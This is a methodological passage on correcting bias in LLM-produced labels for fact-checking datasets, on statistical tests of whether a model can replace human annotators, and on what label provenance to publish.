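The full method uses a separate statistical model to predict each label from the labeller's output and other information, but the labeller's own label can also serve as the prediction. Suppose the labeller marks ten claims as false (1) when all ten are true (0), and an expert checks one of them, which had a 0.1 probability of being chosen. The checked claim gets the value 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.1 = −9, and the other nine stay at 1. The average is 0, which is correct. But nine claims still have the wrong label, and −9 makes no sense as a label for the tenth. This kind of correction can therefore fix an estimate of how common false claims are, but it can't produce a clean dataset for training or testing.

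Egami and colleagues tried their method on 18 datasets, including one of 500 texts labelled for misinformation. An old open model was 77.6% accurate on it. Estimates of the share of misinformation based on the model's labels alone were off by 9 percentage points, and their 95% intervals contained the true share in only 0.6% of trials. After correction with 100 expert labels, the bias disappeared and the intervals contained the true share in 96.2% of trials. The typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 using the 100 expert labels alone. Adding about 35 more expert labels would have reduced the error by the same amount, so the main benefit here was removing the bias.

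The guarantee holds only if researchers know each claim's chance of being selected for expert labeling and no claim's chance is zero. Sending experts only the claims on which models disagree breaks this rule, but also sending them a random one in 50 of the rest satisfies it. The expert labels must also be right, because the correction doesn't remove mistakes that the experts share with the model.

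The labeller must be independent of the validation sample too. If researchers choose the prompt that does best on those 500 claims, the model will look more accurate than it is on the other claims. They can choose the prompt using a separate set of claims. When the expert labels are also needed to train the model, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a method that makes better use of them than setting some aside for training.

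Finally, the sample has to come from the same collection as the claims it corrects. Suppose the model calls half of a new batch of claims false. Taking off the same 7 points would give 43%, but this is only right if the model's average error hasn't changed. If the new batch just has more false claims, it is better to use the confusion matrix. In the old sample, the model called 91.7% of the false claims false and 11.8% of the true ones. The new share of false claims is then

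(50% − 11.8%) / (91.7% − 11.8%) = 48%

Angelopoulos and colleagues applied this idea to count plankton in images from 2014, using expert labels from 2013. For claims, the method assumes that the model's error rates on true and false claims stay the same. That is doubtful if the new claims are about a different subject or an event after the model's training, so new expert labels are safer in those cases.

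### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to test whether a model labels well enough to replace a human annotator. The test compares the model with at least three people on 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one person at a time and measures whether that person or the model agrees more with the remaining people.

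Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe label 100 claims. To compare the model with Ana, we check which of them agrees better with Ben and Chloe on each claim. The model does better on 8 claims, Ana does better on 12, and they tie on 80. Ties count for both, so the model does at least as well as Ana on 88% of claims, and Ana does at least as well as the model on 92%. The model wins against Ana if a statistical test shows that its percentage is higher than hers minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. We repeat this for Ben and Chloe, and the model passes overall if it wins against at least half the annotators, after a correction for running several tests.

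Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. In the example, the model passes easily with an allowance of 0.2 but fails with 0.1 on the same labels. The allowance is largest for experts because their time is the most expensive, so a model can pass against experts while doing somewhat worse than they do. That may be acceptable for training data, but it is risky for a test set.

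At least one model passed with some prompt on nine of Calderon and colleagues' ten datasets, but none of the datasets consisted of claims labelled true or false. The closest task was probably rating whether summaries were consistent with their source articles, and most models failed it. The models were from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

When there is only one expert, such as a fact-checker whose rating is already published, researchers can recruit non-experts and test whether their labels or the model's are closer to the expert's. This works for archives such as PolitiFact's, but it can only show that the model is a good substitute for a non-expert.

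The original test also needs the same people to label all the items, which rarely happens in crowdsourcing. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, disagreement (1 − alpha) may rise by at most 10%. For example, if alpha is 0.60 among people, it must be at least 0.56 with the model.

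The tests covered 18 models and 20 datasets, though not every model was tested on every dataset. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%). They passed in 95 (47%) if success with any of up to five prompting methods counted, but this figure is generous because extra attempts make passing by luck more likely. About 100 items were often enough.

Passing is weak evidence that a model labels well when annotators barely agree, because the allowance grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a model that labelled at random started to pass once alpha among annotators fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only if alpha is at least 0.2. Both tests also use agreement among annotators as a stand-in for the truth, so a model can pass by repeating a mistake that most annotators make.

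### What to publish

Other researchers can only check or correct the labels if the dataset records how each one came about. For the claim that Ardleby closed its bridge three times, a full record might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and original post | The rewritten claim, with the resident's post and photo |
| Reference time | 9 March 2026 |
| Model | Exact version, settings and the date it ran |
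| Prompt | Full text, including the label definitions |
| Evidence | Saved copies of the three council pages, with retrieval dates |
| Model's label | Refuted, with the full answer |
| Expert labels | First expert: refuted; second expert: not enough information |
| Final label | Refuted, decided by a third expert |
| Chance of selection for expert review | 1 in 50 |

The model version should be recorded with each label, because a dataset can contain labels from more than one model. Lenz Research's dataset did after an older Claude model was used in place of Claude Fable 5. Links to evidence aren't enough, because the linked pages can change. A claim can match one version of a source and contradict another, as with the 37 cardiology claims that followed a different edition of the guidelines.

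The dataset should also document who the experts were, what instructions and training they had, and how often they agreed. *When Hate Meets Facts* sets a good example by releasing every annotator's and model's labels separately, along with both sets of final labels. If the experts' corrections overwrite the model's labels, nobody can calculate how the two differed, and users can't correct the labels that no expert checked.
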